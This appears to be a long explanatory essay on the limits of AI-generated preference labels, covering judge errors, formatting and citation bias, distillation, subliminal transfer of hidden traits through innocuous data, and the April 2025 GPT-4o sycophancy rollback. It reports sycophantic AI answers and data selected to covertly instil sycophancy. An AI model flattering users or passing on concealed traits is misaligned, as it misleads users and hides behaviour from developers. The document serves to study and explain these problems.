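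Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidates, so their variety reflects what one model produces when asked for diverse values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that varied output can include viewpoints the relevant population doesn't support. It can also omit views that many people hold. Zhang and colleagues accept that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. Showing that ordinary sampling misses two well-known dimensions establishes a problem, but the remedy would need to work for many other preferences.

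A later study suggests that candidates written to express different values, as in Community Alignment, often agree with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a judge model to grade each answer's agreement with the user on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The two answers scored the same in 69.8% of Community Alignment pairs, 51.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 39.6% of pairs from Anthropic's data. Labels on those pairs can't be used to tell whether raters like being agreed with.

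When the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other two datasets, so ties don't fully explain the weaker preference in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think representative raters and more varied candidates may better capture objections to undue agreement. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the candidates.

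### Human labels with the same gap

These findings change how to interpret the experiments that compared human and AI labels on the same pairs. The near-tie that Lee and colleagues found is good evidence about the labels, but not about preferences that no one could express by choosing between the paired responses. If both summaries of a post leave out the detail a reader cares about most, a person and a model can agree on which is better, and neither label will record the reader's preference for including that detail.

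The switch to AI labels doesn't cause this loss, because the human labels lacked the information too, so putting human labels back into training would not restore it. But the loss can make the switch look safer than it is. The more alike the candidates are, the fewer chances people and an AI judge have to disagree about values, and a developer who sees few such disagreements may conclude that the judge shares people's values.

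Human labels may help make the candidate responses more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on those choices makes conventional answers more common, and if the trained model then writes the next round of candidates, raters will have less variety to choose from.

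How much this matters depends on what users want. Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, so many of them may lose little on everyday prompts, but Indians chose it only 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't argue that developers should train models to satisfy every preference, but developers can't weigh a preference that is missing from the data.

Written comments from raters can reveal such preferences. A devout rater choosing between two secular condolences, for example, can write that neither mentions God. The exploratory study invited participants to describe the answer they had wanted, and in Community Alignment raters explained 44% of their choices. But the standard training methods use only the choice, so a comment has no effect unless somebody reads it or builds it into the training.

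## User corrections that AI judges failed to credit

Unlike raters, users give feedback without being asked, such as when they tell a chatbot that its code doesn't run or that it has a date wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the messages that users sent later in a conversation.

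Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original question. A reward model that was given the question but not the complaint preferred the version informed by the complaint just 19% of the time, and Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and that the reward model failed to detect this.

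### Damaging answers and repairing them

To know which answer was right, Don-Yehiya and colleagues introduced errors into answers they could assume were correct. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make four damaged copies of each. One copy reverses a cause and its effect, one omits a crucial detail, one swaps a name or number for a plausible wrong one, and one inverts a piece of logic, such as a true-or-false condition.

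In one example, the correct answer tells the user to delete inactive accounts with the database command `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`. The damaged answer gives `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account, but the sentence around the command reads just as smoothly.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual message, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error. A model then revised the damaged answer twice, once with this message and once with only a general instruction to improve it. The two revising models were Gemini 3 Flash itself and a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

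Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro served separately as grader and judge. As grader, it read the correction and decided whether each revision had fixed the error. As judge, it compared the two revisions without seeing the correction and picked the better one or declared a tie, much as an AI labeller does when producing preference data.

The researchers repeated all this with 1,000 corrections that another model had picked out of public logs of real conversations. They left out corrections that reflected one user's circumstances, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

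| Answers and revising model | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Judge right where only the revision with feedback worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Constructed, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

Feedback helped both models in both settings. (The paper's detailed tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model on constructed answers, but the gain exceeds 30 points either way.) Vaguer messages, such as a bare "wrong" or "nope", helped less, raising the repair rate by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

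### What the judge preferred

Across all the constructed answers, the judge chose the larger model's unaided revisions 37.8% of the time and the revisions made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Its preference for unaided revisions isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions had usually fixed the error and the unaided one might have been better in some other way. The last column of the table therefore covers only the cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the unaided one had not. In those cases, a judge that prefers the unaided revision or calls a tie has missed the error.

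The judge could find these errors under easier conditions. It chose the original answer over its damaged copy 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of damage, but those two texts differed in only one place. Two revisions differ throughout, so the missing half of a database command is only one of dozens of differences.

Many of the other differences are matters of polish. According to a model that classified the changes, revisions made with feedback more often improved the content, while more of the changes in unaided revisions were to tone, concision and layout. To test whether polish was swaying the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took unaided revisions that had failed and revised them again, with or without the correction. In 123 cases, only the version revised with the correction fixed the error, and the judge picked that version 34.2% of the time. Both versions had been revised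 twice, so an extra round of revision can't explain the preference.

If a developer used such verdicts as preference data, the judge's errors would carry over into training. On the constructed answers, leaving out ties, the judge favoured the larger model's real repair by 54.6 to 39.0. In the formula that links scores to choices, that gives the repaired answer a lead of about 0.3, compared with about 3 from a rater who noticed the error 95% of the time. Training on the judge's labels would still favour the repaired answer, but much too weakly.

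On the real conversations, the odds were 34.0 to 62.8 against the repaired answer, which corresponds to a score about 0.6 lower than the faulty answer's. Training on labels like these would teach a model to prefer faulty answers to repaired ones, and a win rate from the same judge would be wrong in the same way.

### Errors shared by writer and judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges badly on questions where it can't repair an answer by itself. They couldn't test this on Gemini 3 Flash's own revisions, because where it succeeded both with and without feedback, there was no faulty revision for a judge to reject. Instead, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions, using only the constructed cases where the revision made with feedback was right and the one made without it was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it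 had repaired the answer without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback.

The second group contains at most 205 cases and may be much smaller. With 60 cases, for example, the margin of error on the 72.2% would be about 11 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may also arise because some errors are hard for anyone to spot, whether they are writing or judging. The experiment doesn't separate this general difficulty from a weakness particular to one model.

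Other work makes the basic finding more believable, though. *No Free Labels* (2025) compared AI judges with people who had marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to 160 new business and finance questions. The judges agreed with people much less often on questions they couldn't answer themselves. High average agreement can hide this problem if a judge can answer most of the questions.

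A stronger judge helps when the model writing the revisions is weak. In the constructed cases where only one of two revisions had worked, Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions correctly 67.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on about 81% of the same pairs. In a preliminary test with revisions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time. But on Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it was right 54.6% of the time, about the same as Flash itself at 54.4%. A developer training its best model may not have a stronger judge, and methods in which a model scores its own answers cannot use one.

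A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, better judges and the models they judge could fail on the same questions, although on fewer of them.

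Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven developers answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and the majority view counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

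independent votes. With φ at 0.391, nine judges come to 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators gave. The questions also ask for a classification rather than a preference, but the models had a similar result, about two effective votes, on a pairwise preference benchmark. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and even a unanimous panel is not a substitute for checking against people.

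### How far the result can be trusted

Models did nearly all the work in the Don-Yehiya study, including deciding which repairs had succeeded, so the grader's reliability matters. Human annotators checked a sample of its verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on 94 constructed answers but only 0.24 on 63 real ones.

The real conversations in the table's last column are suspect because the grader decided which cases went there. Over all 1,000 real conversations, the judge preferred the larger model's revision with feedback 32.5% of the time. Among the 215 where, according to the grader, only that revision had worked, the judge preferred it 34.0% of the time. That second figure is the study's most striking but also its least reliable, because so small a difference means that either the judge overlooked nearly every real repair or the grader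 identified few of them correctly. For the smaller model, the judge's preference rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, so the grader probably identified some real repairs there.

The grader checks whether a revision did what the correction requested, and one of the two revisions was written to do exactly that. Corrections in the constructed cases are true by design, but real users are sometimes mistaken. A revision that follows a mistaken correction would count as a repair, although a judge would be right to reject it. The filter for personal requests was also imperfect. An annotator disagreed with 7.3% of its decisions in a sample of 165 and couldn't assess another 6.7%.

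The constructed cases have a different limitation because they involved no users. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the corrections, and it knew the right answer because it had just removed it. These cases therefore show that a hint written with knowledge of the answer improves a revision, and that a judge without the hint often can't tell that the revision is better. They don't show that people know things that models don't. Only the real conversations provide evidence about that, and their grading is the weakest.

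Nobody knows whether people would have judged the pairs better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison and found it too hard, because the answers were long and covered many specialist subjects. A paid rater skimming two pages of code might overlook the missing condition, just as the judge did. So the study is compatible with the experiments in which AI labels matched or beat those of unaided people. The user has an advantage over both rater and judge, because the user may have run the command or known from the start what the answer had to do.

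The paper speculates that models can't acquire this signal through distillation or self-improvement, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the constructed errors without feedback, and a more capable model might repair most of the rest.

The study also did not train a model on the corrections. Liu and colleagues did train models on users' complaints. Training on answers informed by the complaints usually raised scores on a benchmark of short questions. On a benchmark of longer, more complex questions, it lowered every score compared with training on answers written without the complaints, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. GPT-4 did the scoring, so the same bias may have hidden some of the benefit. But some of the drop may also be real, because training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes when the user has already given precise instructions.

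### Citations and Markdown

Two smaller comparisons from 2026 used people's own choices as the standard. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of scientific answers with references. The data included 12,249 comparisons from the site SciArena, made by researchers, and 169 from the ResearchQA dataset, made by annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. Four openly available models judged the same pairs in both orders. Hou, Daumé and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the other features, including length, constant.

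On SciArena, people slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. An increase of one standard deviation in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by about 3.5. With each of the four AI judges, the same increase in diversity raised the chance of winning by 5 to 7 points. Three of the judges also favoured longer answers, but people on SciArena didn't.

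Some answers in the ResearchQA pairs had a citation number with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited. People were less likely to prefer answers with more of these mismatches, by about 10 points for each standard deviation. None of the AI judges showed a detectable penalty. The human estimate is imprecise, anywhere from 3 to 17 points, and the results are correlations, so people may have been reacting to some other fault in carelessly referenced answers. If the difference is real, though, training on the judges' labels would remove pressure to keep references in order.

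The judges gave some weight to citations. When Hou and colleagues gave references the wrong years or shuffled the words in their titles, the judges' preference for the altered answers fell by 6 to 20 points. When they swapped the web addresses between references, so that each link led to the wrong source, it fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the judges. A reader would notice the swap by clicking on a link, but the judges, unlike the human annotators, couldn't open the sources.

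AI labels may add a preference about Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, that people don't share. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models compared answers with the same content, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs, which appeared in random order. Both could see the formatting, and Soumik had designed the comparison.

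| Who chose | Preferred the Markdown version |
|---|---|
| Two people | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, so neither format seems to have had much advantage for them. With 60 human verdicts, the 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and two people can't represent readers in general. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large for the margin of error to explain, but Llama's could easily be chance.

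Some of the preference for formatting may also be reasonable. In the full set of 50 pairs, it was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure can help a reader, and weakest for creative writing. But even a mild excess of this preference would affect a large share of training labels, because most answers can be formatted.

### Which gaps better tools or prompts could close

Formatting bias is the easiest to deal with. A developer can convert both answers to plain text before the judge sees them, which removes the bias along with any legitimate credit for layout. Instructions to the judge work less well. Soumik's bias score runs from 0 for no preference to 1 for always choosing Markdown. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

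Changing the prompt made little difference in the citation study too. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning left at least 84% unchanged. Tools look more promising. A short program can check whether every citation number has a matching reference, and a judge that can open links could check whether the sources exist and support the text. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges such access, along with rubrics for good citation practice, but they didn't test either.

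Errors that the judge can't detect are harder to fix, and adding more judges helps little. Standard vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one, even when given the correct answers. In *No Free Labels*, reference answers written by people helped, but those written by the judge itself helped only on questions it could already answer. For code, running both versions on a test database would have exposed the missing condition, but only if the database included an active account.

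The user's correction may be the most useful thing to give a judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded constructed answers with the correction available, it agreed closely with people about which ones were fixed. The same model was right on barely half of the larger model's difficult cases when it compared revisions without the correction, evidently more for lack of information than lack of ability. Similarly, the earlier reward model's preference for answers informed by complaints rose from 19% to 48% once it could read the complaints.

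This works only if developers keep collecting corrections from people, because a model simulating the user may miss the same faults as the judge. When a real user writes that the command wiped every account, a developer can add that fault to a test even if nobody had thought of it before.

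## What distilled labels remove and what they add

Training can use more or less detail from an AI judge's comparison of two answers. Often the judge gives just a choice, A or B, which a reward model learns from exactly as it would from a person's choice. The judge can also supply probabilities, as in Constitutional AI. A developer with access to the probabilities of a stronger "teacher" model can skip the comparison and train a student model to match them for every token. These methods are all distillation in the broad sense, but they differ in how much of the teacher's uncertainty reaches the student, and some also pass on things the developer never asked for.

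### From verdicts to token probabilities

Lambert traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who trained a student on "soft labels", the teacher's probabilities for all the options instead of only its top choice. In a language model, the options are the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "scatters" 60% and "bends" 30% as the next token in a sentence about blue light, a soft label records both numbers.

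Developers who can see only the teacher's text train the student to imitate answers the teacher generates. With enough samples, the student still learns roughly how often the teacher produces each answer. As a shortcut, developers often keep only one high-probability answer per prompt, which discards the alternatives before training starts.

A student trained by imitation also practises only on text the teacher wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from its teachers this way. The method normally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so developers mostly use it within their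 own model families.

A developer who has no stronger model to use as a teacher can use the same model with a hint. For Composer 2.5, a coding model, the software company Cursor had a judge check the model's attempts against a list of common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint, and the model learned to produce the hinted output without the hint. This resembles learning from a user's correction, except that a bug missing from the list never leads to a hint.

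### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Write q(y) for the teacher's probability of an output y and p(y) for the student's. Then

forward KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

reverse KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Imitating the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, and on-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the student can't do that, for example because it is much smaller.

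Suppose the teacher explains why the sky is blue in technical terms 99% of the time and in everyday words 1% of the time, and the student only ever gives the technical explanation. The forward KL is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to an explanation the teacher sometimes gives. The reverse KL is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Even if the teacher used everyday words 30% of the time and the student still never did, the reverse KL would be only about 0.36.

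Now suppose 10% of the student's answers are ones the teacher would produce once in a million times. The forward KL is about 0.11 and the reverse KL about 1.06. Reverse KL weights every term by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student lightly for omitting an answer and heavily for producing one that is unlikely under the teacher. A student that can't reproduce all of the teacher's answers does best by concentrating on the most common ones. On-policy sampling strengthens this effect, because the teacher can't score an answer that the student never generates.

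Developers often want this, since the student makes fewer strange mistakes. But if the plain explanation was already uncommon in the teacher's outputs, distillation may remove it entirely.

### How a 70–30 split turns into near-certainty

Disagreement between people can disappear earlier, in the labels. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score gap that corresponds to any split of opinion:

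s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If a judge picks A 99 times in 100, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6. Both sets of labels favour A, so a test that compared only which answer usually wins would find no difference.

The size of the gap matters when A's advantage competes with another quality. Suppose A is the technical style and being correct is worth 2 points. With the human labels, a correct answer in plain words beats a technical one containing an error, by 2 to 0.85, but with the judge's labels, the technical answer wins.

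Training can erase the human split even when the labels preserve it. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(s/β), where s is the answer's reward score and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, a 70–30 preference for A produces odds of (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The finished model gives A 70% of the time when β is 1, but favors A by about 4,800 to one when β is 0.1. At that setting, human labels also produce a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer, so AI labels aren't the only cause of lost variety.

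### Ties that the judges seldom called

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) compared human and AI verdicts on 175 pairs of conversations. In each conversation, one model played a customer with a given personality and another helped book a hotel or restaurant. Two people per pair chose the assistant they thought the customer would find more satisfying, or marked the two "About the same". They chose a tie in 22% of their ratings. The two judge models chose ties less often: GPT-5-mini in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 in just one pair (0.6%).

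The people nevertheless agreed with the judges more often (59.0%) than with one another (47.4%). Without ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as support for the judges. It does support using them to pick a likely winner, but it is weaker evidence that their labels can stand in for people's. If 70% of people prefer A, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The judge scores better than a person partly because it leaves out the minority's preference. The same arithmetic may explain why GPT-4 agreed with UltraFeedback's students slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

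The ties are hard to interpret. The raters were guessing how satisfied an imaginary customer would be, so "About the same" may sometimes have meant "I can't tell". Even so, a judge that picks a winner in nearly every pair records a preference where the raters were unsure.

### Why people disagree, and whether models know

Losing disagreement would improve the data if most of that disagreement were carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that studied candidate responses) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, it found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so someone training on it would have seen less disagreement.

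The researchers then read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, where a careful rater might have corrected a careless one, played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the pairs, but most of the raters' disagreements look like differences of taste.

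Ordinary reward models barely distinguished pairs of answers that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored its preferred answer 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points above it when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every annotator's label instead of a combined one reduced this gap overall, but the gap still didn't separate divided pairs from agreed ones. AI judges also still picked winners where people were split, which penalised models for asking what an ambiguous question meant.

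This information is lost in processing, so a developer who keeps each person's label can recover it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used all the individual labels to train a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer. The model was better at distinguishing pairs of answers people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking an AI judge the same question many times is no substitute for keeping the labels, because that measures how unsure the judge is, which may have little to do with how divided people are.

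### Model collapse

These losses could build up if each generation of models learned from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeatedly training models on model output narrows what they produce, and that rare cases disappear first. Sampling is part of the reason. If 1% of answers are of some rare kind and the next model learns from 100 answers, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model trained on no examples of the rare kind may not produce any for its successor to learn from.

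Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry, because it mostly affects a single model training on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. He cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among other evidence. In the example above, adding 100 human-written answers to every generation would give the rare kind a new 63% chance of appearing each time, so it could never disappear permanently.

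The reply is convincing about collapse, and models trained largely on synthetic data have kept improving. It is less reassuring about whether any particular rare preference survives. Human data can restore only the preferences it contains, and a quality filter that learned its standards from a judge may remove unusual answers along with bad ones.

### Number sequences that change a model's favourite animal

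Distilled data can also add traits from the teacher model that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often said "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

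The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could change all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the most restricted version named the cat 87% of the time. Each figure comes from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so both are towards the upper end.

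Developers often restrict fine-tuning to keep its effects narrow, but here the restriction strengthened the student's preference for cats. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that liking cats is a simpler way to account for the numbers than memorising them. More data also strengthened the preference, and with 500,000 sequences even the unrestricted student picked it up strongly.

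That corrects *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found that transfer peaked at a medium add-on size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The earlier paper used one learning rate for every size, and the peak vanished when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each.

The evidence for other limits is stronger. After Nief and colleagues trained one student, it named the wolf 50% of the time, up from 9%, but this fell to 13% when they removed the standard system prompt (the opening instructions) used in training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. So a developer who finds no transfer in one set-up can't assume there will be none in another.

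### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, set out the mathematics in a form that a simplified version can convey. Let v be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the number task respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. One training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJv, where η is the step size. To find how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the product with v:

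v · ηJᵀJv = η|Jv|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it, whatever the task. If v was a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small step along v increases the student's preference for them too. If the student started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, so the product would no longer be a square and could be negative.

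The proof covers a single small step, and real training takes thousands. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to many steps, where part of the pull towards the teacher remains but the guarantee no longer holds. In their experiments with small image classifiers, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying outputs unrelated to digits, on images of pure noise. This worked only if the student and teacher had started from the same initial weights.

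Feng and colleagues detected weak transfer of animal preferences even between language models built on different base models. This transfer is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, but its answers usually keep faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models can often spot.

### Labels and scores from a biased judge

In these experiments the teacher wrote the training text. A judge that only chooses between the student's own answers can pass on much less information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed to love cats. The preferred answer was the sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction, and the rejected answer was the one whose probability rose least.

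After DPO on these labels, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's, close to the 6.5-point increase from training on sequences generated by a teacher model that favored cats. Reversing the labels lowered the preference by 7.9 points. The effect was larger for lions and weakest for pandas. But the procedure exaggerates the danger because it isolates the bias by comparing the judge with an unbiased copy of itself. An ordinary judge's labels mostly reflect things other than its bias.

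In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that advantage. Their students wrote numbers or invented words, and the judge's full score was the reward. For each set-up, they compared runs whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the student's preferences moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance would explain. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animal the student named changed in only two set-ups, which could be chance.

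When the judge came from a different model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any set-up, and larger judges produced none either. Judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced students in some of the twelve set-ups tested, though by the end of training two of the six clear shifts were away from what the judge favored. The practical risk for a developer is greatest when a model's judge is a copy or close relative of the model, which is common. Human labels don't allow this kind of transfer, because a human rater shares no weights with the student.

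### What reading the data can't reveal

Even a careful reading of Cloud and colleagues' data can't reveal everything it transmits. A person who read every number would find no mention of owls, and the language models the researchers asked to inspect such data couldn't identify the animal either.

This also applies to real preference data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic raised a small model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction. Training on them made five models more sycophantic, including four with no connection to the scoring model. The researchers cut every answer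 to its first 20 tokens but changed no labels, so checking the labels one by one would not have exposed the bias. The selection was deliberate, but a developer who uses a model to choose which pairs to keep could introduce a milder bias by accident.

Other kinds of test can find some of what readers miss. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the data. In theory, the teacher's own instruction fits best. On the number sequences, their method recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, and it succeeded even for models that had not picked up the trait in training. On the selected preference pairs, at least one of three attempts pointed to the hidden trait for almost every model, while on randomly chosen pairs the method nearly always produced a generic prompt. Another promising sign is that the weight changes such data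 would cause line up with the change that gave the teacher its bias, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

These methods work best when a short instruction produced the trait. Hu and colleagues' search was much less reliable when the researchers built the bias into the teacher's internal activations instead. A model's whole character may not fit into ten sentences, and a developer who has trained a judge over many months has no single instruction to recover. The result also depends on how the data is used afterwards, since the same 25,800 sequences gave one student a favourite animal but left another almost unchanged.

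## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can also add behaviour that a developer doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' ratings of its answers. OpenAI admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

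The results ranged from funny to alarming. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

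OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Complaints started at once. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### The thumbs-up signal

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning against several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. When these signals conflict, their relative weights determine which answer training favours. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when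 OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Several small adjustments could together produce flattery that none of them produced alone. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.1 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Under the earlier formula for ideal reinforcement learning, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the finished model flatters 27% of the time with the first weighting and 88% with the second.

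OpenAI has not explained how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that it trained a reward model to predict them. Such a model would differ from the usual kind, which learns from comparisons between two answers, because each thumb rates only one. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer therefore doesn't mean that the user preferred it to a franker one. The ratings also come only from people who bother to click. Lambert attributes thumbs-down clicks to frustration but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He suspects that thumbs-up clicks partly reward answers that bait people into further conversation, and that the resulting score was too easy to over-optimise.

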